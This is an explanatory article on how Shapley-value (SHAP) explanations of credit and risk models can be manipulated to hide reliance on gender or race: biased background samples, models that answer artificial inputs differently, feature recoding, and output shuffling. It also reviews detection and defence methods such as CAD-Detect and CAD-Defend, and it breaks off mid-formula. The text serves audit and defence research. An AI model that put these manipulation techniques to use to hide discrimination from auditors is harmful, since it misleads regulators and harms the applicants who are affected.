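# Making Shapley-value explanations robust to manipulation, and detecting when they have been manipulated

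## What a Shapley explanation computes and where it can be manipulated

A Shapley-value explanation divides one output of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. If a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 60, the explanation might start from the average score of a comparison group, credit 22.5 points to her income and deduct 12.5 for her gender. Lloyd Shapley proposed the division rule in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to model outputs under the name SHAP, which now refers to both a family of methods and a widely used software library.

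Developers use these explanations to find faults in their models. Auditors use them to check whether a decision depends on a protected feature, such as gender or race, that should not affect it. The organisation under audit benefits if the explanation looks harmless, and it usually controls some of the material the auditor uses to compute it.

### The Shapley formula, worked through

The calculation treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. A coalition is the set of features treated as known at one step. The value function, *v*, assigns a worth to each coalition. This is usually the model's average output when the known features keep the values of the person whose prediction is being explained and the other features take values from other people, who make up the background data. An interventional value function fills in the missing features independently of the known ones,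 while a conditional value function fills in values that are plausible given the known ones.

For a model with *d* features, which together form the set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature *i*, which is how much the model's average output changes when *i* joins the coalition *S*. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) interpret the fraction in front of it as the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the features join in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

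Take an invented lender whose model uses only income (high or low) and gender. It gives 20 points to a woman with low income, 60 to a woman with high income, 30 to a man with low income and 90 to a man with high income. The applicant is a woman with high income, so her score is 60. The background data contain four people, one of each kind. With an interventional value function the four coalitions have these values:

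| Known features | What the model scores | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | The four background people as they are | (20 + 60 + 30 + 90) / 4 = 50 |
| Income | High income, with each background person's gender | (60 + 60 + 90 + 90) / 4 = 75 |
| Gender | A woman, with each background person's income | (20 + 60 + 20 + 60) / 4 = 40 |
| Income and gender | The applicant herself | 60 |

Two features can join in two orders. If income joins first, it adds 25 points (from 50 to 75), and gender then takes away 15 (from 75 to 60). If gender joins first, it takes away 10, and income then adds 20. Averaging over the two orders gives income 22.5 and gender −12.5.

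The two attributions sum to 10, which is the applicant's score of 60 minus the background average of 50. This is the efficiency property, and it holds for any number of features:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \text{average output over the background data}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the person under explanation. Shapley proved that only one rule combines efficiency with three further conditions: interchangeable features receive equal shares, a feature that never changes any coalition's value receives zero, and the shares add up correctly when someone adds two games together.

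A feature with no effect on any coalition receives zero, but a feature can also receive zero when the model depends on it heavily. Suppose the background data contain only the two women. The average output is now 40. Knowing that the applicant is a woman changes nothing, because everyone in the background is a woman too, so gender receives exactly 0 and income receives 20. Efficiency still holds, since 60 − 40 = 20. The model is unchanged and still gives a woman with high income 30 points less than a man with the same income.

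Both sets of figures are arithmetically correct, but one compares the applicant with everybody and the other compares her with women. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference point, each input gets half the credit. With (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. They compute the second case with Integrated Gradients, a related attribution method, and the Shapley formula gives the same result. They conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to a stated reference and value function, so an auditor who receives only a number for gender has an incomplete answer.

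### Exact values and estimates

Exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and *d* features form 2^*d* coalitions, so ten features require 1,024 values and twenty require more than a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. A program can instead estimate Shapley values by drawing random orders of the features, recording each feature's marginal contribution in each order and averaging the results. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

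KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values by regression. It samples coalitions, obtains the model's average output for each, and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per feature. The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions and constrains the coefficients to satisfy efficiency. The coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly if the regression includes every coalition, but sampling introduces some estimation error. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it without seeing inside the model. By default it uses the interventional value function.

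LIME, an older method, alters one input in many ways, collects the model's outputs for the altered versions, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving the most weight to the versions nearest the original. Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP is the same kind of regression with different weights, derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

When the model is itself linear and the calculation treats the features as independent, no sampling over coalitions is necessary. The attribution of feature *i* is then *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight in the model. This is linear SHAP. The attributions start from the model's average output. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept as the starting point, which is correct only when the weighted feature averages sum to zero.)

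Many models for tabular data, such as credit records, consist of decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced TreeSHAP, which uses the trees' structure to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. This is much faster than sampling methods, which they estimated would need almost two days of processor time for basic explanations and over three years for explanations of feature pairs on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits.

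TreeSHAP has two variants, which compute exact Shapley values for different games. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes the path-dependent variant as the default. This variant fills in missing features according to how the training data passed through the trees. It aims at conditional Shapley values but approximates them imperfectly, and its game depends on the particular trained trees. By 2023 the default was the interventional variant, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). This variant uses background data and depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Both variants avoid the noise that comes from sampling coalitions, but this does not show that the background data used by the interventional variant were a fair choice.

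### The audit

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of a model that a company wants to deploy. The company keeps both the model and a dataset of people's features and outcomes confidential. The auditor can submit inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot inspect how it works.

The auditor first asks for the model's outputs for everyone in the dataset, split by the protected feature, here gender. The company can supply these without revealing anything else about them. The difference between the two groups' average outputs is the demographic parity gap. If the gap is large, the company can reply that the model never uses gender, and that the gap comes from other features that differ between men and women, some of which may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

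To test that reply, the auditor uses Shapley values. The auditor explains the model's output for each member of the disadvantaged group, using the other group as background data, and averages the attributions over all pairs of people from the two groups. By the efficiency property, these averages sum to the gap between the groups, so each feature receives a share of it. For this calculation, the auditor must also be able to query the model at arbitrary inputs, including combinations of features that belong to no real person, and must have complete records for some people in each group. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of records.

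If the protected feature has a large negative attribution, the auditor concludes that the model relies on it explicitly, and the company may not deploy the model. If the attribution is small, the company can argue that more acceptable features account for the gap. *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE* (Blesch, Wright and Watson, 2023) describes a simpler version, in which a bank must by law pass a fairness audit before it may use a credit model and fails if gender receives a high importance score. In both versions the company benefits from a small number. But a small number can be weak evidence that the model does not rely on the protected feature. In the example with the all-female background, a model that treats men and women very differently produced a gender attribution of zero.

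The company in this scenario holds the model, the data and the scores. In other arrangements, different parties hold them. An intermediary, such as a platform or a contractor, may pass the model's scores on to users or auditors, and can alter them even if the model's developer is honest.

### Direct use and correlated features

A model's outputs can differ between groups because the model uses the protected feature directly or because it uses other features that correlate with it. Shapley values can distinguish these two cases, as an example with two hypothetical lenders shows.

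The first lender uses the model from the worked example. Half of its female applicants and half of its male applicants have high incomes. Women score 40 on average and men 60. When women's scores are explained against a background of men, gender receives −20 and income receives 0, so the explanation attributes the whole gap to gender.

The second lender's model does not use gender. It gives 20 points to everyone and 40 more to people with high incomes. Only a quarter of its female applicants have high incomes, compared with three quarters of the men, so women score 30 on average and men 50. The gap is again 20 points, but this time income receives −20 and gender 0.

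Laberge and colleagues draw the same contrast with two models that both classify every case correctly, and they call the second kind indirectly unfair. Whether indirect dependence is acceptable depends on the other feature. They give the example of decisions based on physical strength, which correlate with gender for biological reasons; in a job that requires lifting, the correlation may be unavoidable. Using a postcode that stands in for race would be harder to defend. An auditor who checks only whether the protected feature has zero attribution is testing for direct use, and the result doesn't show whether any indirect dependence is acceptable.

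The separation also depends on the value function. With a conditional value function, gender would generally have a nonzero attribution in the second lender's model, because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected income.

The reverse can also happen. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group and who both get their loans, even though the model penalises debt more severely for one and rewards income more generously for the other. Comparing outcomes would not reveal this difference. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation computed after the fact from a model's outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair, because doing so requires causal assumptions that the data cannot supply. Their argument applies even when everyone is honest, but it does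 not rule out the narrower task of making sure that an auditor receives the correct attribution for the model, comparison group and features in question.

### Four places where an explanation can mislead

Even that narrower task can fail at four points, each of which someone other than the auditor may control: the model's outputs on artificial inputs, the choice of background data, the coding of the features, and the assignment of scores to people.

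An artificial input mixes features of different people, such as one person's age of 22 and another's thirty years as a customer. The interventional value function produces many such inputs, because only the empty and full coalitions are sure to use real people's records. With ten features, the other 1,022 coalitions all rest on mixtures. A model can therefore keep its scores for real applicants unchanged and still look harmless, if it behaves differently on the mixtures. The bank in Blesch and colleagues' illustration uses gender to score real applicants, but its scores for artificial inputs depend on the loan rate as a percentage of income. Checking the efficiency property does not reveal this, because the Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the background average, and both of these come from real inputs and are correct.

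Choosing biased background data changes the comparison group but not the model or its outputs. Suppose a linear model deducts 5 points from every woman. Under linear SHAP, each woman's gender attribution is −2.5 if half the background people are women, but only −0.5 if nine tenths are. An imbalance that crude would be easy to spot, but Laberge and colleagues found that a company can shrink the attribution with a sample whose model outputs closely resemble those of the full dataset. Small samples are routine, and some of the SHAP library's tools draw 100 background examples at random when the user supplies more. An auditor who reruns the calculation on the company's sample will also get exactly the company's figures, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how the sample was selected.

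A less obvious way to manipulate a Shapley explanation is to change how features are coded. A model may receive age as a number or as a set of brackets, and race as one column or as a separate yes-or-no column for each group. These choices change the players in the game, and therefore their shares, even though the facts about each person stay the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, so each condition receives one third. If two of the conditions are columns that encode a single feature, their shares add up to two thirds, but if the explanation treats that feature as one player, it receives one half. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examined such effects for two protected features, age and race, tracking each feature's average attribution and average rank. Changing the representation shifted the apparent importance of a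 sensitive feature, in some cases without retraining the model. Because coding choices are a normal part of data preparation, it is hard to tell a convenient choice from a dishonest one.

Someone can manipulate scores after the model has computed them. In output shuffling, they reassign the scores within a list, so that one applicant receives the score the model gave to another. The model, the background data, the coding and the set of scores don't change, so neither does the average or any other summary that ignores who received which score. A Shapley explanation may not reveal the shuffling because its value function is itself an average.

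### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers call an explanation robust in three different senses, and a method can do well in one of them and badly in another.

An explanation is usually called robust if it is stable, meaning that a slight change in the input changes the attributions only slightly. Pachl, Langer and colleagues give a medical example of instability in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, their survey of the literature up to March 2024. Someone alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and a radiologist then takes a biopsy from the wrong place. Researchers test stability by explaining many slightly altered copies of an input and measuring how far the attributions move, for which there are several metrics.

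An auditor who faces a strategic company needs attributions that stay correct when the company has altered the model, the data, the coding or the scores. Pachl and colleagues distinguish this case from the medical example, where the input changes. Here the input stays fixed and the model or the explanation procedure changes. Stability metrics are of little use against this kind of manipulation. With the all-female background, every female applicant receives a gender attribution of zero no matter how much her income varies, so the explanation is perfectly stable but hides the model's dependence on gender. Sarpong and Commey list smoothed attributions as the remedy for adversarial manipulation, but smoothing addresses small input changes. For models that behave differently on artificial inputs, they recommend keeping the queries close to real data.

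Testing whether explanations stay correct under manipulation requires experiments in which the truth is known. Blesch and colleagues, for example, used German credit data and a model they had built to decide real cases by gender alone. They knew that a correct explanation must rank gender first, so they could count how often the explanations did. Such experiments are evidence that a defence works against the manipulations the researchers tried, but weaker evidence that it works against a company that knows the defence and adapts to it.

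"Robust" can also mean that an outsider can check whether the reported attributions came from the stated model, data, coding and scores. Such checks require disclosure, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions that includes the reference data, the value function, the definition and grouping of features, the number of samples and the random seeds. An auditor with these details can repeat the calculation but, as with the company's sample, getting the same result does not show that the inputs were trustworthy. Tests of the inputs themselves provide stronger evidence. Laberge and colleagues' auditor already has the model's outputs for the full dataset and can compare them with the outputs for the sample that the company later provides. The value of such a test depends on how often it detects a manipulated sample and how often it wrongly flags an honest company's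 sample.

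## Detecting models that answer artificial inputs differently

A model that can recognise artificial inputs can apply one rule to them and another to real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that decided real cases by race or gender alone and artificial ones by something harmless. SHAP and LIME then usually ranked some feature other than race or gender first.

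### Why the mixtures mislead SHAP

Suppose a lender gives every man 80 points and every woman 20. An auditor explains the score of a woman with heavy loan repayments against a single background person, a man with light repayments. Gender and repayments are the only features, so there are four coalitions, and two of them produce mixtures: a woman with light repayments and a man with heavy ones. An unmanipulated model scores the mixtures by gender, as it scores real people. A manipulated model scores them by repayments, giving 80 points for light repayments and 20 for heavy ones.

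| Known features | What the model scores | Honest model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The man | 80 | 80 |
| Gender | A woman with his light repayments | 20 | 80 |
| Repayments | A man with her heavy repayments | 80 | 20 |
| Gender and repayments | The woman | 20 | 20 |

With the honest model, gender takes away 60 points in either order, so it receives −60 and repayments receive 0. With the manipulated model, gender never changes the value: it leaves 80 at 80 if it joins first, and 20 at 20 if it joins second. Gender therefore receives 0 and repayments receive −60. The attributions sum to −60 in both cases, and both real people keep their scores. (A real model needs more than two features before a mixture looks unlike anyone in the data.)

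Efficiency sometimes limits the deception. If both people have light repayments, the manipulated model gives both mixtures 80 points, but the woman's real score is still 20. Efficiency requires the attributions to account for this 60-point difference, and the Shapley formula splits it evenly, giving each feature −30. The explanation understates the role of gender but no longer hides it. Slack and colleagues use efficiency to explain why some of their models misled SHAP less often than others.

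The experiments used three data sets that later studies have often reused. COMPAS contains records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected to study a tool that predicts reoffending. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants, and Communities and Crime describes 1,994 communities in the United States. When the harmless rule used one feature, SHAP no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature in 84% of the COMPAS test cases, 85% of those from German Credit and all of those from Communities and Crime. When the rule combined two features, the figures for COMPAS and Communities and Crime fell to 67% and 71%. LIME did worse with a single harmless feature, failing to rank the sensitive one first in 91% of German Credit cases and in every case from the other two data sets.

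On real test cases, the models that misled SHAP gave the same prediction as the openly biased model only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the data set, because they sometimes misclassified a real person as a mixture. An auditor could not prevent the manipulation by changing the size of the background data. It was equally effective when Slack and colleagues summarised the background with 5 or 15 representative points at the time of the audit, instead of the 10 they had assumed when they built the models.

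### Comparing an answer with the answers for similar people

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposes a test for such models and a way to correct their explanations. The auditor can submit inputs to the model but receives only final decisions, such as approve or refuse. The company doesn't know which explanation method the auditor uses or when the audit happens, and can learn about the audit only from the inputs it receives.

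The method relies on conditional anomaly detection, which looks for answers that are unusual given the input. It flags an input *x* with answer *y* if the probability of *y* given *x* is below a chosen threshold. For example, refusing an applicant would be suspicious if the model approves nearly everyone who resembles them. Ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, is little help here because SHAP and LIME produce unusual inputs in every audit, even when the company is honest.

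The auditor cannot observe this probability directly, so Carmichael and Scheirer estimate it with KNN-CAD (*k*-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detector). The auditor first collects records of real people, which should not come from the model's training data, and obtains the model's decision for each. For any new input, the procedure finds the most similar real records. In their experiments, Carmichael and Scheirer used the 15 most similar records and measured similarity by putting all features on a common scale and adding up the absolute differences.

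The program divides these neighbours into those who received the same answer as the new input and those who received the other answer, and it computes one distance for each group. This can be the average, the median or the largest distance in the group; the experiments used the largest. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Suppose the model refuses an applicant whose distance is 0.2 to similar people it also refused and 0.8 to similar people it approved. The score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, so the refusal looks normal. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, because the model approved the people most like this applicant. Equal distances give 0.5. If none of the neighbours received the other answer, the program treats *d*_other as infinite and the score is 1, and if none received the same answer, the score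 is 0.

The formula comes from taking the logarithm of *d*_other / *d*_same and applying the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Carmichael and Scheirer treat the result as a probability, but it is a ratio of distances, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of similar people received the same decision.

The choice of distance affects what the score can reveal. Gender is one feature among many, so the neighbours of an artificial man may include real women whose other details match his. If the model decides real cases by gender, it gives these women and the nearby men different answers, and the score may end up near the middle whether or not the model treats the artificial man as it would a real one. The procedure is also best suited to models with few possible answers. If a model produces a number, such as a credit score, the auditor has to sort the outputs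 into bins, and a change within a bin does not affect the anomaly score.

### From individual scores to a verdict on the model

A low score for one input is weak evidence of manipulation, since an unmanipulated model also gives different answers to similar people when they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. CAD-Detect therefore compares two sets of scores. The auditor uses most of the real records (90% in the experiments) as the pool of possible neighbours. CAD-Detect then scores the remaining real records and the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generates around them. The two sets of scores should be similar if the model treats both kinds of input alike, but many of the artificial inputs should have low scores if the model switches to another rule for them.

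CAD-Detect compares the two sets of scores by drawing a cumulative curve for each, which shows the share of scores at or below each value. Lower scores make the curve rise earlier, which increases the area under it. The test statistic is the area for the artificial inputs minus the area for the real ones, and CAD-Detect flags the model if this difference reaches a chosen threshold.

For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the full cumulative curve equals 1 minus the average score. The gap is therefore the average score for real inputs minus the average for artificial ones, apart from small numerical errors. If real people average 0.9 and artificial inputs average 0.7, the areas are 0.1 and 0.3 and the gap is 0.2. A negative gap means the model's answers to artificial inputs fitted the neighbouring answers slightly better than its answers to real people did.

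Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three data sets, with models that followed simple rules. For real inputs, the manipulated models used only race in COMPAS, only gender in German Credit and only the white share of the population in Communities and Crime. For artificial inputs, they used loan payments relative to income in German Credit, and one or two unrelated features in the other data sets. With an honest model for each data set, this gave three honest and five manipulated cases for each explanation method.

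| Data set | SHAP gap, honest | SHAP gap, manipulated | LIME gap, honest | LIME gap, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separated the honest models from the manipulated ones, but for LIME only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. The range is narrower for LIME because it creates artificial inputs by adding random noise to feature values from the data, while SHAP combines those values without adding noise. LIME's inputs lie further from real people, so even an honest model's answers to them look odd, and the gap is well above zero without any manipulation.

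The LIME result is fragile because a single audit could easily put an honest model and a manipulated one in the wrong order. When Carmichael and Scheirer repeated each experiment ten times, the average gap was 0.11 for the honest COMPAS model and 0.12 for the manipulated Communities and Crime models, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The rule also flags a gap that equals the threshold, and the largest honest gaps were 0.00 for SHAP and 0.11 for LIME, so the lower ends of both ranges depend on rounding. The honest and manipulated models are still well separated for SHAP.

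### Thresholds chosen after the fact

Carmichael and Scheirer found these thresholds by looking at the same gaps that the thresholds had to separate. An auditor has only one model, one gap and no label. Suppose SHAP gives a gap of 0.06 for a new credit model. A threshold of 0.04 would flag the company and one of 0.08 would clear it, yet both worked perfectly in the experiments. The wide range of thresholds that work for SHAP is good evidence that the gap responds to this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't show which threshold an auditor should use.

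There are also too few cases to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag an honest company. A test that wrongly flagged half of all honest companies would still clear three in a row one time in eight. These three honest models also followed very simple rules. There may be good reasons for a real credit model to treat unusual combinations of income, age and debt differently, which could widen its gap even if nobody intended to deceive. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the method as effective "given a user-defined threshold", so the user still has to choose the threshold, which is the hardest part.

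A more demanding test uses models that played no part in building the detector. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests a different manipulation detector this way. It splits 1,500 models into about 1,050 for training the detector, 210 for validation and about 240 for testing. CAD-Detect has no comparable estimate of its false alarms.

CAD-Detect can run on a small fraction of the millions of artificial inputs in a full set of explanations. On COMPAS, the results became steady with more than about 1,000 artificial inputs, and the neighbour scores hardly deteriorated when only 10% of the training records were available. However, the records must be real and represent the people the model normally judges, and Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that such data can be expensive or difficult to collect. If the company supplies the records, it partly controls the standard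 against which the auditor compares the model's answers.

### Removing suspect inputs before explaining

A positive result from CAD-Detect gives the auditor reason to distrust the explanation but does not provide a better one. CAD-Defend is meant to produce a better explanation by filtering the artificial inputs. For each person whose decision the auditor wants explained, SHAP or LIME generates artificial inputs as usual, and CAD-Defend gives each one a neighbour score. It discards those that score below a threshold, then generates and scores replacements until the usual number of inputs have passed. It then calculates the explanation from these inputs.

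In the lender example, the filter would ideally discard the man with heavy repayments if the model gives him 20 points and the real men most like him have 80. The remaining answers would be consistent with the rule for real people, so gender should appear in the explanation again. The experiments used a threshold of 0.75, so *d*_other must be at least three times *d*_same. With a strict threshold, the program can spend a long time generating replacements. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest limiting the number of rounds or lowering the threshold when this happens.

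The effect was measured by correlating each explanation's ranking of the features with the features that the model used, so a higher figure is better. On German Credit with SHAP, manipulation lowered the correlation from 0.24 to 0.12, and the filter raised it to 0.27. The changes on COMPAS were small. The honest model scored 0.29 and both manipulated models scored 0.24, which filtering raised to 0.28 and 0.26.

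The results on Communities and Crime are harder to interpret. Manipulation hardly changed the figure, which was 0.08 for the honest model and 0.07 for the manipulated ones. Filtering raised it to 0.19 and 0.30 for the manipulated models, but also to 0.20 for the honest model. At least some of the improvement on this data set therefore came from a general change in how the explanation works rather than from undoing the deception.

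Carmichael and Scheirer also compared the filtered explanations with ordinary explanations of honest models. The mean squared difference between the attributions was never more than 0.05 and was often 0.00 after rounding. This mean can be small even when the explanations disagree about the important features, because it covers every feature and most features receive almost nothing in either explanation. In a COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, manipulation changed race's LIME coefficient from −0.42 to 0 and that of an unrelated feature from 0 to 0.42, so the explanation was completely wrong. The two squared changes add up to 0.35, which averages to 0.035 over ten features and 0.004 over a hundred.

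The lists of top-ranked features are more convincing. After filtering, race again ranked high in the COMPAS explanations, and gender did in the German Credit ones. The filter fell short in one Communities and Crime case under LIME, where it made the sensitive feature more common in second place but not in first. CAD-Detect still flagged that model.

Even when filtering improves the ranking, the resulting numbers may not be Shapley values. CAD-Defend removes inputs based on the model's answers to them, so some coalitions can lose more of their inputs than others. Carmichael and Scheirer raise a similar doubt about Neighbourhood SHAP, a variant that fills in missing features from similar people. An auditor can use CAD-Defend to find out whether gender matters, but should be careful about reporting how many points gender accounts for.

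### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to correct the explanation without examining individual inputs. They first repeated the COMPAS experiments of Slack and colleagues and got nearly the same results. LIME kept identifying race until the model could recognise artificial inputs fairly accurately, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail earlier but declined gradually. Chauhan and colleagues then multiplied the LIME value by the SHAP value for each feature, hoping to combine the strengths of both methods.

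They report that the combined explanation identified race with an accuracy above 0.8 until the model's recognition of artificial inputs reached an F1 score of about 0.75. (F1 measures classification accuracy, and a score of 1 is perfect.) In their replication, LIME alone began to fail at about the same point, so the combined explanation improves on LIME mainly by declining more slowly after that.

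The models in this test were designed to mislead either LIME or SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one to mislead the product of the two, and that without such a test they cannot fairly compare its robustness with that of either method alone. This is a serious gap for audits, because a company that expects SHLIME would have no reason to prepare for LIME or SHAP separately. The researchers also leave open how well the combination explains ordinary models.

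Multiplying the two methods' values causes further problems. SHAP values can be negative or larger than 1, depending on the scale of the model's output, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1. If both methods give a feature a negative value, the product is positive, so it no longer shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score. Unlike SHAP values, the products also don't sum to the difference between the score and the background average.

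A zero from one method also cancels any attribution from the other. In the COMPAS example above, LIME gave race a coefficient of exactly 0 after manipulation, so the product would be 0 even if SHAP gave race a large attribution. Such a disagreement is quite possible, because Slack and colleagues found that models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. An auditor who kept the two explanations separate would notice it and could investigate, though LIME and SHAP can also disagree about an honest model.

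### When the company expects the test

Most tests of CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend so far have involved companies that did not know about them. Carmichael and Scheirer note that a company might notice an audit from a long run of similar inputs, because an explanation method generates many variations on one person. They recommend that the auditor mix queries about different people, but they don't report an experiment with this precaution.

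The experiments also did not test a company that manipulates only some of its answers. Because the gap is a difference between averages, a few very low scores hardly affect it. If real inputs average 0.9, and 5% of the artificial inputs score 0 while the others also average 0.9, the gap is only 0.045, well below the gaps of the manipulated models in the experiments. A company that alters so few answers should find it harder to hide a strong dependence on gender, but the experiments don't show how much it could hide before CAD-Detect flagged it.

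*Crushing the Evidence*, a preprint from August 2026, tested CAD-Detect on four tabular data sets. The detector flagged the older kind of manipulation, with gaps of 0.20 to 0.22, but missed models whose designer had taken it into account, with gaps of at most 0.026. Those models concealed a trigger, a pattern that produces a chosen output, so the result does not apply directly to a lender that conceals its use of gender. It does mean that a small gap is poor evidence of honesty if the company could have known about the test.

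A small gap also doesn't mean that the model is fair. A lender whose model decides by gender for both real and artificial inputs should pass CAD-Detect, but the ordinary explanation should then reveal the use of gender. CAD-Detect can't detect a lender's choice of misleading background data, because that choice doesn't change the model's behaviour.

An auditor could collect the company's model's answers for real people only, train a separate model to reproduce those answers, and apply SHAP to this imitation. The company's model would then receive no artificial inputs that it could answer differently. But two imitations can reproduce the same answers while relying on different features. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) examines this problem with several imitations of Amazon's product-recommendation system, based on an earlier audit by the news organisation The Markup. Two of the imitations were random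 forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. They differed only in their settings, yet their SHAP explanations contradicted each other.

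## Calculating Shapley values from realistic inputs

A model that behaves differently on artificial inputs can distort an explanation only if the calculation uses its outputs on those inputs. CAD-Defend discards suspicious inputs after the model has processed them. Other defences change the value function so that the calculation relies on realistic inputs from the start. A rule that applies only to unrealistic mixtures of feature values then has little effect on the explanation, but the meaning of the attributions also changes.

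Let *x* be the applicant whose score the auditor wants to explain, and *X* a random person from the population. A subscript *S* picks out the known features and *S̄* the missing ones. The interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

It keeps the applicant's known features and takes the missing ones from random people, whatever the known features are. The conditional value function is

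$$v_{\text{con}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional value function averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known features. It agrees with the marginal value function when the features are independent, which is rare in credit or census records.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose a model outputs an applicant's income and ignores her savings. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.85. The applicant has a value of 2 for each.

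| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Savings | 0 | 1.7 |
| Income and savings | 2 | 2 |

The interventional and conditional values differ only in the savings row. People with savings of 2 have an average income of 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, so knowing only savings raises the conditional value by 1.7. With interventional values, the Shapley values are 2 for income and 0 for savings. With conditional values, savings contribute 1.7 if they are added first and nothing if they are added second. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.85, and income receives the remaining 1.15.

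Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tested this set-up on 500 random points. Conditional values ranked the unused feature above the used one for more than 30% of the points. The researchers calculated the conditional distributions exactly, so estimation error did not cause these rankings.

The same thing can happen to the honest lender from the opening section. Its model ignores gender, but women score 30 points on average and men 50 because fewer women have high incomes. If the population is half female, the overall average is 40. For a woman with a high income, who scores 60, interventional values give income 20 and gender 0. Conditional values give income 25 and gender −5, even though the model does not use gender.

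### Setting a value or observing it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for interventional values on causal grounds: the value of a coalition should measure the effect of fixing its features. Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, restate the argument. Learning that an applicant has large savings changes what we should expect her income to be, but typing a large number into the model's savings field doesn't change the income field. If we distinguish the applicant's real savings from the number in the field, the interventional formula gives exactly the effect of fixing that number. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the gender column therefore has good reason to use interventional values.

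Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional values. (The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) Their first objection to mixtures applies even to honest models. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features showed the opposite number.

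A model separated the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. Interventional values failed to do this in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The mixing process created outliers by combining records with different hidden numbers.

Their other argument concerns redundant columns. If the remaining columns determine an applicant's gender, someone can rewrite a model to give every real person the same score without using the gender column. Gender's interventional value is then zero in the rewritten model, while conditional values are the same for both versions.

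Frye and colleagues showed a milder form of this with about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then changed it to depend less on the recorded sex. The two versions were equally accurate and agreed on 98.5% of the data. The average interventional value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values remained similar.

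Whether the zero is misleading depends on what the audit is meant to find out. The zero may correctly indicate that the second version does not use the sex column directly. The conditional value shows that the predictions still follow information about sex, but not whether that information comes from the sex column or from others. If two columns always move together in real records, realistic inputs can't reveal which one the model uses. Avoiding artificial inputs makes a method more resistant to manipulation, but it also means losing this information.

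### How far the attributions can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put limits on both kinds of instability, from changes to the model and from changes to the input. For two models *f* and *f*′ with *d* features, their bound for Shapley values is

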